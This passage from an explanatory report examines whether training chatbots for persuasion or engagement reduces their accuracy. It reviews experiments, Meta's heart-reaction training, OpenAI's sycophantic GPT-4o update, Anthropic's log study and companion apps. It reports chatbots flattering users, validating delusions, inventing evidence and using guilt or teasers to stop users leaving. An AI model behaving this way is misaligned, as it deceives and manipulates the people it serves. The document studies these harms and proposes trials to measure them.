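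Their chatbot, which followed advice on building rapport, wrote a median of 281 words per conversation, much less than those in later studies. In the 2026 comparison with expert persuaders, the AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to about 55 words per reply and a human typing speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points. Casual users may not read 294 words at a time, so the limited version may be a better guide to how chatbots affect them, and it would also expose them to fewer false claims.

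A written message shifts opinion less than a conversation does, but it can reach people who wouldn't choose to chat. In the British experiments, GPT-4o's 200-word text shifted opinion about two-thirds as much as a conversation. Three readers would therefore account for about as much opinion change as two people who chat, as long as they read the text as carefully as the paid participants did.

### Getting people to talk

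Chen and colleagues base their framework on the political scientist John Zaller's two-step model of persuasion, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Most experiments measure acceptance, because the researchers pay people to receive the message.

To measure the first step, they advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. Advertisements costing $199.74 led to 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message. When the researchers offered a $1 gift card, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 (0.9%) typed at least two messages. The users in these conversations were also less engaged than the paid volunteers recruited through the website Prolific.

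Chen and colleagues then compared the cost of persuading a voter through conversations with the cost through video advertisements on YouTube. They assumed that a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, so 20 conversations persuade one voter. That costs $48 with people recruited on Prolific and between $53 and $74 with people recruited on Meta. They estimated $100 for the advertisements.

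The chatbot's cost advantage comes from a generous assumption by Chen and colleagues that it would keep its full effect outside the study, while advertisements would keep only 1% of theirs. That 1% was the lowest of twelve experts' estimates of how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to ordinary viewing. The highest estimate was 60%, and the median was 14%. At the median, an advertisement would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to between $340 and $530, though this is probably too harsh, because someone typing replies is paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start.

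A campaign's chatbot may also miss the people it could persuade most. In the British experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with the chatbot. A party's chatbot would probably attract mostly the party's own supporters, whose attitudes can't shift as far in its favor.

Distrust could reduce the effect further. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people perceived it as politically biased. Rivals could exploit this by calling a chatbot partisan. But participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia pointed out, whereas a real campaign might hide its purpose.

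People may instead bring their own political questions to a chatbot. Asharq Al-Awsat's November 2026 news report *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study") describes a Yale experiment with about 2,500 people in 35 states who already used chatbots at least weekly. Before the midterm elections, 36% of them asked a chatbot for help in choosing a candidate. After users shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The researchers did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased.

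Such use is still uncommon. The same report cites an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about that year's elections. These people used chatbots without being paid or prompted by an advertisement, but the companies had not told the chatbots to support a candidate. Even so, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports an audit in which 5.1% of chatbots' answers to election questions contained a clear factual error. Such errors can reach many people without any attempt to persuade them, so they are not evidence that optimisation reduces accuracy.

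### An illustration with a million people

The British figures can be used to estimate the effect of a persuasive chatbot on a whole population. Suppose 2% of a million people have one conversation each, an assumed rate about twice the response to the paid Meta advertisement. If each conversation shifts opinion by 9.4 points and 40% of that shift lasts a month, then a month later the average opinion across the million people has moved by 0.02 × 9.4 × 0.4, or about 0.075 points on a 100-point scale.

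At the British average of 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate, the same 20,000 conversations would contain about 18,000 inaccurate claims. The next table keeps the population at a million and the share that lasts at 40%, and varies the other assumptions.

| Uptake and chatbot | Conversations | Shift in average opinion after a month | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
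| 0.9%, average British condition | 8,800 | 0.03 points | 7,900 |
| 2%, average British condition | 20,000 | 0.075 points | 17,900 |
| 2%, most persuasive British conditions | 20,000 | 0.13 points | 131,000 |
| 2%, GPT-5.6 Terra | 20,000 | 0.10 points | 7,300 |
| 8%, average British condition | 80,000 | 0.30 points | 71,700 |

The last row shows what would happen if everyone in a group as large as Pew's 8% talked to a chatbot that argued for one side. The third row uses the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive, with a 15.9-point effect and about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation. The shift in opinion is 69% larger than in the second row, while the number of inaccurate claims, which opinion polls don't measure, is more than seven times as large.

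The fourth row uses the July 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Terra, which would shift opinion more than the average British condition while producing less than half as many inaccurate claims. Changing the model can therefore affect the number of false claims more than doubling the number of people who talk to it does.

These totals do not measure the harm caused by optimisation. The chatbots in the average British condition were already trying to persuade, and about 94,000 of the claims in their 20,000 conversations would be accurate. Without a chatbot, people might have spent the time reading a misleading leaflet or talking to a well-informed friend. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that the effect of AI persuasion on how well informed people are depends on what it replaces.

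### Why real-world effects are hard to find

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues that the laboratory results will be hard to reproduce at scale. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is harder. In *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted for the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Their reasons, summarised in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, include that mass persuasion is generally difficult and that the intended audience is hard to reach.

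The Meta experiment supports Simon's point about attention. The 2024 record is weaker evidence about later elections, because the models have become more persuasive and campaigns have found other ways to reach people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 2026 reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Voters still have to reply, but they don't have to seek out a chatbot. The UK government's AI Security Institute, several of whose researchers worked on the British experiments, also describes the real-world effects as uncertain.

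The lack of visible effects may be partly because few people have looked for them. Lukasz Olejnik, who writes about influence operations, says he knows of no state agency or company that tries to identify such operations by analysing conversations. Outsiders normally cannot read private chats, whereas they can collect public posts.

Surveys would also fail to detect an effect as small as the one in the illustration. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, a survey would need about 2.5 million people in each of two groups to reliably detect a difference of 0.075 points. Thousands of conversations could therefore have misled people even if election results and polls show no effect. The lack of a visible effect is still good evidence against the very large effects that some people predicted for 2024, because ordinary surveys could have detected those.

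Repeated conversations could make the effects larger. Suppose someone talks to the same chatbot about the same issue every month, each conversation adds 9.4 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift lasts until the next conversation. The shift would level off at about 15.7 points just after each conversation and 6.3 points just before the next. Later conversations would probably add less, though, because people would have heard the arguments before. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research. Inaccurate claims would keep accumulating, reaching nearly 11 per person after a year at the average British rate.

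A small average effect can also matter in a close election. Suppose a million people vote and 20,000 of them first talk to a chatbot that supports one candidate. If one in 25 changes sides, as in the American experiment, the candidate gains 800 voters. If the conversations took place a month before the election and a third of the effect lasted, about 270 would remain. That could decide the race only if the margin was a few hundred votes. A rival with a similar chatbot could cancel out the gain, but voters would then hear inaccurate claims from both sides.

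## What records of deployed systems show

Polls and election results are too coarse to detect most effects a chatbot might have, but the companies that run chatbots have much better records. They can give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users, count how many come back, and classify what the model told them. Some of this information has become public through company papers, explanations of a failed update, and employees who spoke to journalists.

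Records of deployed systems cover people who chatted without being recruited or paid, so several objections to laboratory studies don't apply. The records concern engagement rather than political persuasion.

A record would show that pursuing engagement made a product less accurate only if it showed that the company optimised for engagement, that the model changed as a result, that people used it more, and that its statements became less accurate. If people did not use it more, the loss of accuracy would be a failed update rather than a trade-off, because the company would have gained nothing in exchange.

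### Live tests of engagement training

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can give a reply a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and they do so for about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then used the reward model to train new versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights.

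Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each. The versions differed only in how much weight the hearts received. Every version also earned rewards for helpfulness and safety, scored by other reward models trained on expert annotators' judgements.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
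| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score before release | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests before release | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. The 9.7% increase may not be statistically significant, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent dozens. It would lose significance if the true variance were 17% larger than they assumed, while the 28% increase would remain significant even if the variance were eight times as large.

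The models trained to earn hearts from users sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. Hearts would therefore be a poor training target for a company that wanted longer conversations. The aggressive version sometimes repeated its goodbyes to users who had typed gibberish.

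The test therefore shows that approval rose, but not whether use did. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. But people who like a chatbot probably both give it hearts and come back, so this correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts keeps users. The live test could have shown whether it does, but the paper reports no retention figures for the three versions.

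The paper by Han and colleagues also doesn't report how factually accurate the replies were, though they did notice that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Selecting replies by a score unrelated to accuracy need not make them less accurate, but adding that score to other rewards weakens the influence of any that favour accuracy. The drop in helpfulness is consistent with this, but a reply can also be unhelpful because it ends the conversation too soon. The helpfulness score has no natural zero, so the reported 16% drop for the aggressive version can't be read as a 16% loss of helpfulness or accuracy.

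*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how developers built 15 generations of social chatbots, based on Llama 3.1, for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between July 2024 and April 2025. They used real users' conversations and reward models that estimated engagement. In seven-day randomised comparisons, seven of eight newly deployed models increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, which presumably mean how many people chatted and how much.

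The best of eight noisy results tends to overstate the typical gain. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from optimising for engagement, since the models improved in other ways. The share of instructions they followed rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, and people may have preferred a more competent chatbot. The headline results do not include accuracy, which would be hard to define for a chatbot that plays a fictional character.

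An older test found much larger effects. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, used a reward model to reject low-scoring drafts, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did to make replies more persuasive. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased retention by more than 30%. The tests used groups of 10,000 new daily users and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-J was weak even by the standards of 2023, so choosing among its drafts may have helped more than it would with a current model. But the result shows that a company can increase retention among real users with a reward model trained on their behaviour.

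In Meta's test of hearts, the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people make few requests with checkable answers. Researchers could therefore miss a loss of accuracy if they look only at the average over all conversations. If training lowers accuracy by 5 points in a tenth of conversations and doesn't change it in the rest, that average falls by only half a point.

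### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. During that time, users mocked ChatGPT for being too flattering. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

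Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users and compared ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. It says these users seemed to like the model, but gives no figures. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers had narrowed many candidates down to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

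User approval therefore influenced the update twice. It was part of the reward during training, and it was one reason OpenAI chose HH over the other candidates. If OpenAI had removed the thumbs-up signal from training, user approval would still have influenced which candidate it chose.

OpenAI says some expert testers reported before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because the users who tried the model had responded well. After the release, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm, and then restored the previous version of the model.

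An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Neither account gives an accuracy figure for the update. The public record shows that the model became more agreeable, but not whether it made more false statements.

OpenAI says that its routine tests, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, "generally looked good". This is weak evidence that accuracy held up, because such tests largely did not detect the loss of accuracy in the warmth experiments. OpenAI also tracked hallucination and deception, but mostly to follow overall progress rather than to decide whether to release a model.

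#### What OpenAI restored

OpenAI restored a version from late March 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. So OpenAI responded to the public reaction by withdrawing an extremely sycophantic version within days, but left a less sycophantic one in use for months.

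Judging by the dates, this may also be the March 2025 version that did badly on accuracy in the British experiments. If so, the same model was unusually agreeable and, when instructed to persuade, unusually inaccurate, but that doesn't show that user feedback caused the inaccuracy.

People who tried HH before its release preferred it, while those who posted complaints afterwards did not. The first group judged it while using it and the second chose to post, so neither necessarily represents ordinary users after a month of use. OpenAI withdrew the update too quickly for anyone to learn whether it would have kept more users or driven them away.

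#### Cases of serious harm

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In some of the conversations, ChatGPT said things that were plainly false, such as telling an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation.

These cases show that a deployed chatbot can endorse delusions, with grave consequences. They do not show how often this happens, because journalists are more likely to hear about conversations that end badly. They also do not isolate the effect of the April update, because it was in use for only a few days and the reported conversations extended through the spring and summer.

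OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate came from a sample drawn after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. Without a matching estimate for GPT-4o, or for similar people who don't use chatbots, it can't show how many of these users ChatGPT made worse.

#### Engagement as a target

OpenAI continued to measure engagement after the withdrawal. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, though it did not judge success by time spent or clicks. The post treats returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, which may often be right, but people also return to a chatbot that flatters them.

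In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that his message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is direct evidence of an engagement target, but a company can meet such a target with new features or lower prices, and the memo does not show that OpenAI trained any model to meet it.

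Some users remained attached to GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reported protests before its planned retirement on 13 February 2026, partly over the colder personality of GPT-5.2. OpenAI said 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune put at roughly 100,000 people. Newer models had been available for months, so the remaining users were presumably those who liked GPT-4o most, and their loyalty is weak evidence of what other users prefer.

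### What conversation logs contain

Interviews and protests reveal unusual cases, but researchers need a sample of ordinary conversations to estimate how common those cases are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025.

They looked for conversations that could "disempower" someone by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to act against their values. Only the first of these is closely related to accuracy. Its severe form covers replies that confirm a delusion or supply fabricated information, and its moderate form includes replies that validate a questionable belief or fail to challenge a misperception.

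Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for reality distortion potential on a four-level scale from none to severe. It rated the potential as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, it found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of harm, compared with about 5% on health and wellness and less than 1% on software development. A single average for a general assistant therefore greatly understates the risk to people who use it for personal advice.

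Claude most often distorted reality by validating something the user already believed. It also gave unjustifiably precise answers to questions nobody could answer, but it rarely invented things outright. In the Old Bailey experiments, by contrast, models learned to make up evidence. A fact-checker who scores only the claims a chatbot introduces could miss the main problem, because the false claim often comes from the user.

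#### How far to trust the classifier

Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. This is an easy standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Severe cases are also so rare that a small rate of false alarms could account for many of those reported. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe, false alarms would make up over 40% of the severe cases it reported.

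The study probably missed some cases too. Its first filter dropped about a tenth of the relevant conversations in a validation test, and each conversation shows only part of a user's life. A user who acts on bad advice and regrets it may never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

#### Whether users rated these conversations more highly

Sharma and colleagues examined ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

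Ratings also differed by whether users appeared to notice the harm. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were still above average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't their own. This is what one would expect if people reward a chatbot for its mistakes unless they recognise them, in which case they penalise it.

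The data do not establish that interpretation. Nobody showed the same users a more accurate reply to see which one they preferred. Users looking for confirmation may rate any friendly answer highly, and most users never press either rating button. Differences between topics are a less likely explanation, since the pattern was similar within each topic.

The share of flagged conversations in the rated sample also rose during the year, especially after May 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase was gradual. The people giving feedback may have changed, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any model.

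Higher ratings for such conversations do not automatically affect training. In an offline test, the researchers generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose among them. This changed the share of disempowering replies little. A company that collects such ratings can thus avoid amplifying the problem, at least under mild selection, but an ordinary reward model may do little to remove it.

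### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance rather than answers, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six such apps responded when a user tried to leave.

The researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each app and checked them for emotional manipulation, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or the promise of a secret. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

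The "1,200 real farewells" in the abstract came from simulated users of real apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's first four messages, and the researchers chose the farewell from a fixed list. Real users may say goodbye less often or in different circumstances. In logs that De Freitas and colleagues examined separately, 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, contained a farewell. If users of the five apps said goodbye at similar rates, the apps would respond manipulatively to a farewell in roughly 4–9% of conversations.

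The audit also doesn't show why the apps behaved this way. De Freitas and colleagues point to the apps' financial incentives and to the contrast with Flourish, but Flourish differs from the others in many ways. Users create Character.ai's characters, so a clingy reply may reflect the personality a user wrote. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it had published its method of optimising for engagement two years earlier.

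#### Separate experiments on staying longer

To test whether such replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues built their own chatbot with GPT-4 and paid 1,161 people to talk to it for 15 minutes. When they said goodbye, it replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages copied from the apps. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

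This is good evidence that the wording caused people to stay, because the researchers assigned it at random. But the wording added less than a minute and a half after a paid session, and enjoyment was not why people stayed. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative message, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

Longer conversations don't necessarily mean more loyal users. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using the app. They said they would be more likely to quit when the messages expressed neediness or tried to restrain the user. Messages promising one more thing did not have this effect, although they had kept people talking longest. A company that tracked both session length and cancellations might therefore drop the needy and restraining messages but keep the more effective promise of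 one more thing.

None of these experiments measured factual accuracy. A chatbot that says "I exist solely for you" is making a false claim, but most of the tactics were questions or hints, which can exploit a user without lowering an accuracy score.

### Which links the records contain

None of these records contains all four links.

| Record | Engagement objective | Change in the model | Rise in use | Fall in accuracy |
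|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts on Meta AI (Han and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in tone and farewells | More hearts, but no figures for use | Not reported; helpfulness score fell |
| Social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (*CharacterFlywheel*) | Yes | Yes | Yes, over seven days | Not among the headline results |
| Chai (Irvine and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in which replies users saw | Yes | Not among the headline results |
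| GPT-4o update (OpenAI; Hill and Valentino-DeVries) | Yes, user ratings and return rates | Yes, more sycophantic | Yes, according to four employees | Not reported |
| Claude conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | Not studied | Trend over time, cause unknown | Higher ratings only | Distortion found, but no comparison that isolates a cause |
| Companion apps (De Freitas and colleagues) | Inferred from business models | Not studied | Only in separate experiments | Not measured |

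The first three links are fairly well established: companies optimise chatbots for approval and use, this changes how the models behave, and real people respond. This weakens the objection that findings about engagement depend on artificial laboratory incentives. But it is evidence only that the conditions for a content effect exist, not that the effect occurs.

Chai's users stayed longer with one model, and Claude's users gave high ratings to some distorted conversations with a different model. Even together, these findings don't show that the replies that kept Chai's users talking were less accurate. A more engaging model could also be more accurate, as Chandna and colleagues' repeated experiment showed for a reward based on human preferences.

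The records also depend on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI explained its update after users had already noticed the problem, and a similar failure that nobody noticed might have stayed private. Han and colleagues removed the reaction rates from a chart comparing ten earlier models. Anthropic's study is more credible because it published findings unflattering to its product, but outsiders can't inspect the conversations. Employees who talk to reporters provide a partial check on official accounts, though they are also a selected group.

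The missing accuracy figures do not show that accuracy stayed the same. Han and colleagues advise developers to check factuality before releasing a model trained on hearts, so Meta may well have done so. Meta had already randomly assigned users to three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts. Fact-checking a sample of replies from each version would have shown whether that weight affected accuracy.

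## Field tests that could decide the question

Meta's live test of heart reactions came close to deciding the question, but Han and colleagues published neither how accurate each version was nor how much people used it. A trial that measured both could show whether training for engagement makes a product less accurate.

### A trial inside a live product

A company and an outside research team could run the trial in seven steps.

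1. The researchers publish their measures, their sample size and the results that would count for and against a trade-off.
2. The company trains two versions of its current model on the same data, with the same rewards for correctness, helpfulness and safety. Only the weight on user approval, or on predicted return visits, differs.
3. The company randomly assigns each user to one version for three months.
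4. The researchers draw one conversation at random from each of several thousand users, and fact-checkers rate its claims without knowing which version wrote them.
5. The company records how many users return after one, four and twelve weeks, how often they chat and how many cancel.
6. At the end, a random subset of users answer factual questions on subjects they discussed with the chatbot.
7. The researchers publish the results, whatever they show.

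Each user has to keep the same version throughout the test, because a decision to return depends on earlier conversations. A three-month test gives people time to discover some of the mistakes. Before fact-checkers see a claim, software should restate it in plain wording, because a cheerful tone could reveal which version produced it.

A more engaging version may also attract different questions. If it draws more requests for personal advice, its accuracy could fall even if it answers every question as well as the other version does. To check whether its answers are actually worse, the researchers could have both versions answer the same questions from conversations before the trial.

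Random variation in training is harder to deal with, because two copies of a model trained in the same way can differ in accuracy, and adding users doesn't remove that difference. If accuracy varies between such copies with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, comparing one copy at each weight gives a standard error of 0.7 points from this source alone. Using four copies at each weight reduces it to 0.35 points.

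A shop could run a similar trial of persuasion, measuring purchases instead of return visits. It wouldn't have to train a model. A reward model could choose the draft most likely to lead to a purchase for half the customers, and the shop could send the other half a draft chosen at random.

### How many conversations to check

The number of independent claims needed from each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

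where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracy rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it exists. For a fall from 95% to 94%, the formula gives about 8,150 claims per version.

Claims from the same conversation are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a question may get several things wrong. If each conversation has five claims and the correlation between them is 0.2, the sample must be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large. That is about 14,700 claims, or 2,900 conversations, per version. The table gives the sample sizes for other falls in accuracy, under the same assumptions.

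| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Independent claims per version | Claims per version, allowing for correlation | Conversations per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.5% | 31,200 | 56,200 | 11,200 |
| 94% | 8,150 | 14,700 | 2,900 |
| 93% | 2,200 | 4,000 | 800 |
| 90% | 430 | 780 | 160 |

Checking 14,700 claims from each version at five minutes per claim would take 2,450 hours in total, or about 61 working weeks for one person. An automated judge would be much cheaper, but if it catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones, the trial would need about 5,500 conversations per version. Professionals would still have to recheck a random sample from both versions, in case the judge makes different errors on each.

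Measuring use takes more people but almost no extra work. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of users who return requires about 39,200 users per version, a number that a widely used chatbot easily has.

Beliefs are the hardest outcome to measure. With five claims per conversation, a 1-percentage-point fall in accuracy adds one false claim in every 20 conversations. Someone who had 40 conversations during the trial would read about two extra false claims and might believe neither. A general knowledge quiz would almost certainly miss any resulting false beliefs, so the questions have to match what each person asked about. Researchers should write the questions using only the user's messages, so that the chatbot's answers do not influence which questions they choose.

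Suppose users of one version get 70% of these questions right and users of the other get 68%. With five questions each and the same correlation of 0.2, the trial needs about 3,000 respondents per version, which means 60,000 invitations per version if 5% of people reply. People who like the chatbot may be more willing to reply, which could bias the comparison.

### What each result would mean

With 2,900 conversations per version, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.7 points on either side of the measured difference in accuracy. The researchers could therefore commit in advance to the following conclusions.

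| Use | Measured accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls by more than 0.7 points | Supports a trade-off |
| Rises | Falls by less than 0.3 points, or rises | Refutes a trade-off of 1 point or more |
| Rises | Falls by 0.3 to 0.7 points | Inconclusive |
| Does not rise | Falls by more than 0.7 points | The training did harm without increasing use |
| Does not rise | Any other result | The trial did not test the trade-off |

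If the true difference is zero, the trial has about an 80% chance of refuting a 1-point trade-off. These thresholds leave out differences between training runs. With four copies at each weight and the variation assumed above, including those differences would widen the interval to about 1 point on either side. The researchers could then refute a 1-point trade-off only if measured accuracy did not fall at all, so they would probably want more copies.

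The 1-point margin is a judgement. It means six errors per 100 claims instead of five, a fifth more. A regulator concerned with medical advice might insist on half a point, which would make the test cost nearly four times as much. The researchers should also sample sensitive topics separately. Detecting a 5-point fall in the accuracy of relationship advice would take only about 160 conversations per version.

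One trial would settle the question for only one product and one level of pressure. A travel assistant that stayed accurate would be weak evidence about a companion app. But if use rose and accuracy held in a general assistant, a companion app and a shopping assistant, it would be hard to argue that optimising for engagement or sales usually reduces accuracy. If accuracy fell in all three, and fell further when engagement or sales was given more weight, critics could no longer attribute the effect to simulated users or artificial instructions.

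### Designs that need less cooperation

Companies often release a new version to a small share of users first. If they choose those users at random, researchers can compare the old and new versions fairly by fact-checking conversations from both groups. But an update usually changes several things at once, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, which makes it hard to attribute a difference in accuracy to any one change. Releasing the change in the approval reward a few weeks before the rest would solve this.

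Researchers could also test whether accuracy falls when a company changes how it earns money. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that it would allow advertising in ChatGPT across Europe. Advertising makes each return visit worth more to OpenAI. If accuracy fell by 1.5 points in countries where advertisements were introduced and by 0.5 points elsewhere, researchers could attribute the extra point to advertising, provided accuracy would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

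However, finding no difference would be only weak evidence that advertising has no influence. OpenAI may run the same model in every country, so advertising revenue could influence its training without causing a difference between countries. The influence could also begin before the first advertisement appears or a year after.

Users can export their own conversations and donate them to researchers, who then need no permission from the company. Donors can also say what they came to believe. But donors are unlikely to be typical users, and they may hold back the personal conversations in which flattery matters most. Several conversations from one person also carry less information than the same number from different people. If accuracy has a correlation of 0.1 between conversations from the same donor, then 2,900 conversations from 290 donors carry about as much information as 1,500 from separate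 donors. A drop in accuracy after a new release would show that the product had changed, but not that engagement was the reason.

Academic researchers could vary the weight on engagement themselves by training an open model on human behaviour. They would give several thousand people free access to an assistant for a month, to use whenever they liked, and record who came back. They would then train a reward model on those records, use it to train one copy of the assistant, train another copy without it, and test both on new people. Unlike experiments such as El and Zou's, this one would not rely on a simulated audience. The model would be weaker than a commercial one and the users would know they were in a study, but the results would be good evidence about whether training for engagement raises or lowers accuracy.

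The cheapest option is to repeat an old protocol on each new model, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did, but with a second prompt for comparison. With five claims per conversation, about 800 conversations per prompt could detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93%. Each round should include the same open model with unchanged weights. If its score changes, the fact-checker or the web has changed. These tests would track the effect of telling a model to persuade, but they would provide no evidence about training for engagement.

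### Ethics and privacy

Researchers would find it hard to justify giving people a version they expect to be less accurate. A company that already rewards its model for winning approval can largely avoid this problem by testing a lower weight on approval against the current one, so that nobody gets a model rewarded more for approval than the existing product. An independent board should still watch for serious harm and be able to stop the trial, and the company should exclude children.

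Users should know that the company is comparing versions and that researchers may read their conversations. They don't need to know which version they have, since knowing could change how they behave. The company should ask for consent before assigning versions, because otherwise more people might drop out of one group than the other.

Conversations with chatbots contain medical, sexual and political details. Fact-checkers can judge many claims without seeing the rest of the conversation, so software can remove names and context first. Some claims, such as that a drug is safe for a particular user, make sense only in context, and researchers should read those only on a secure system that prevents copying.

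### Legal access to company data

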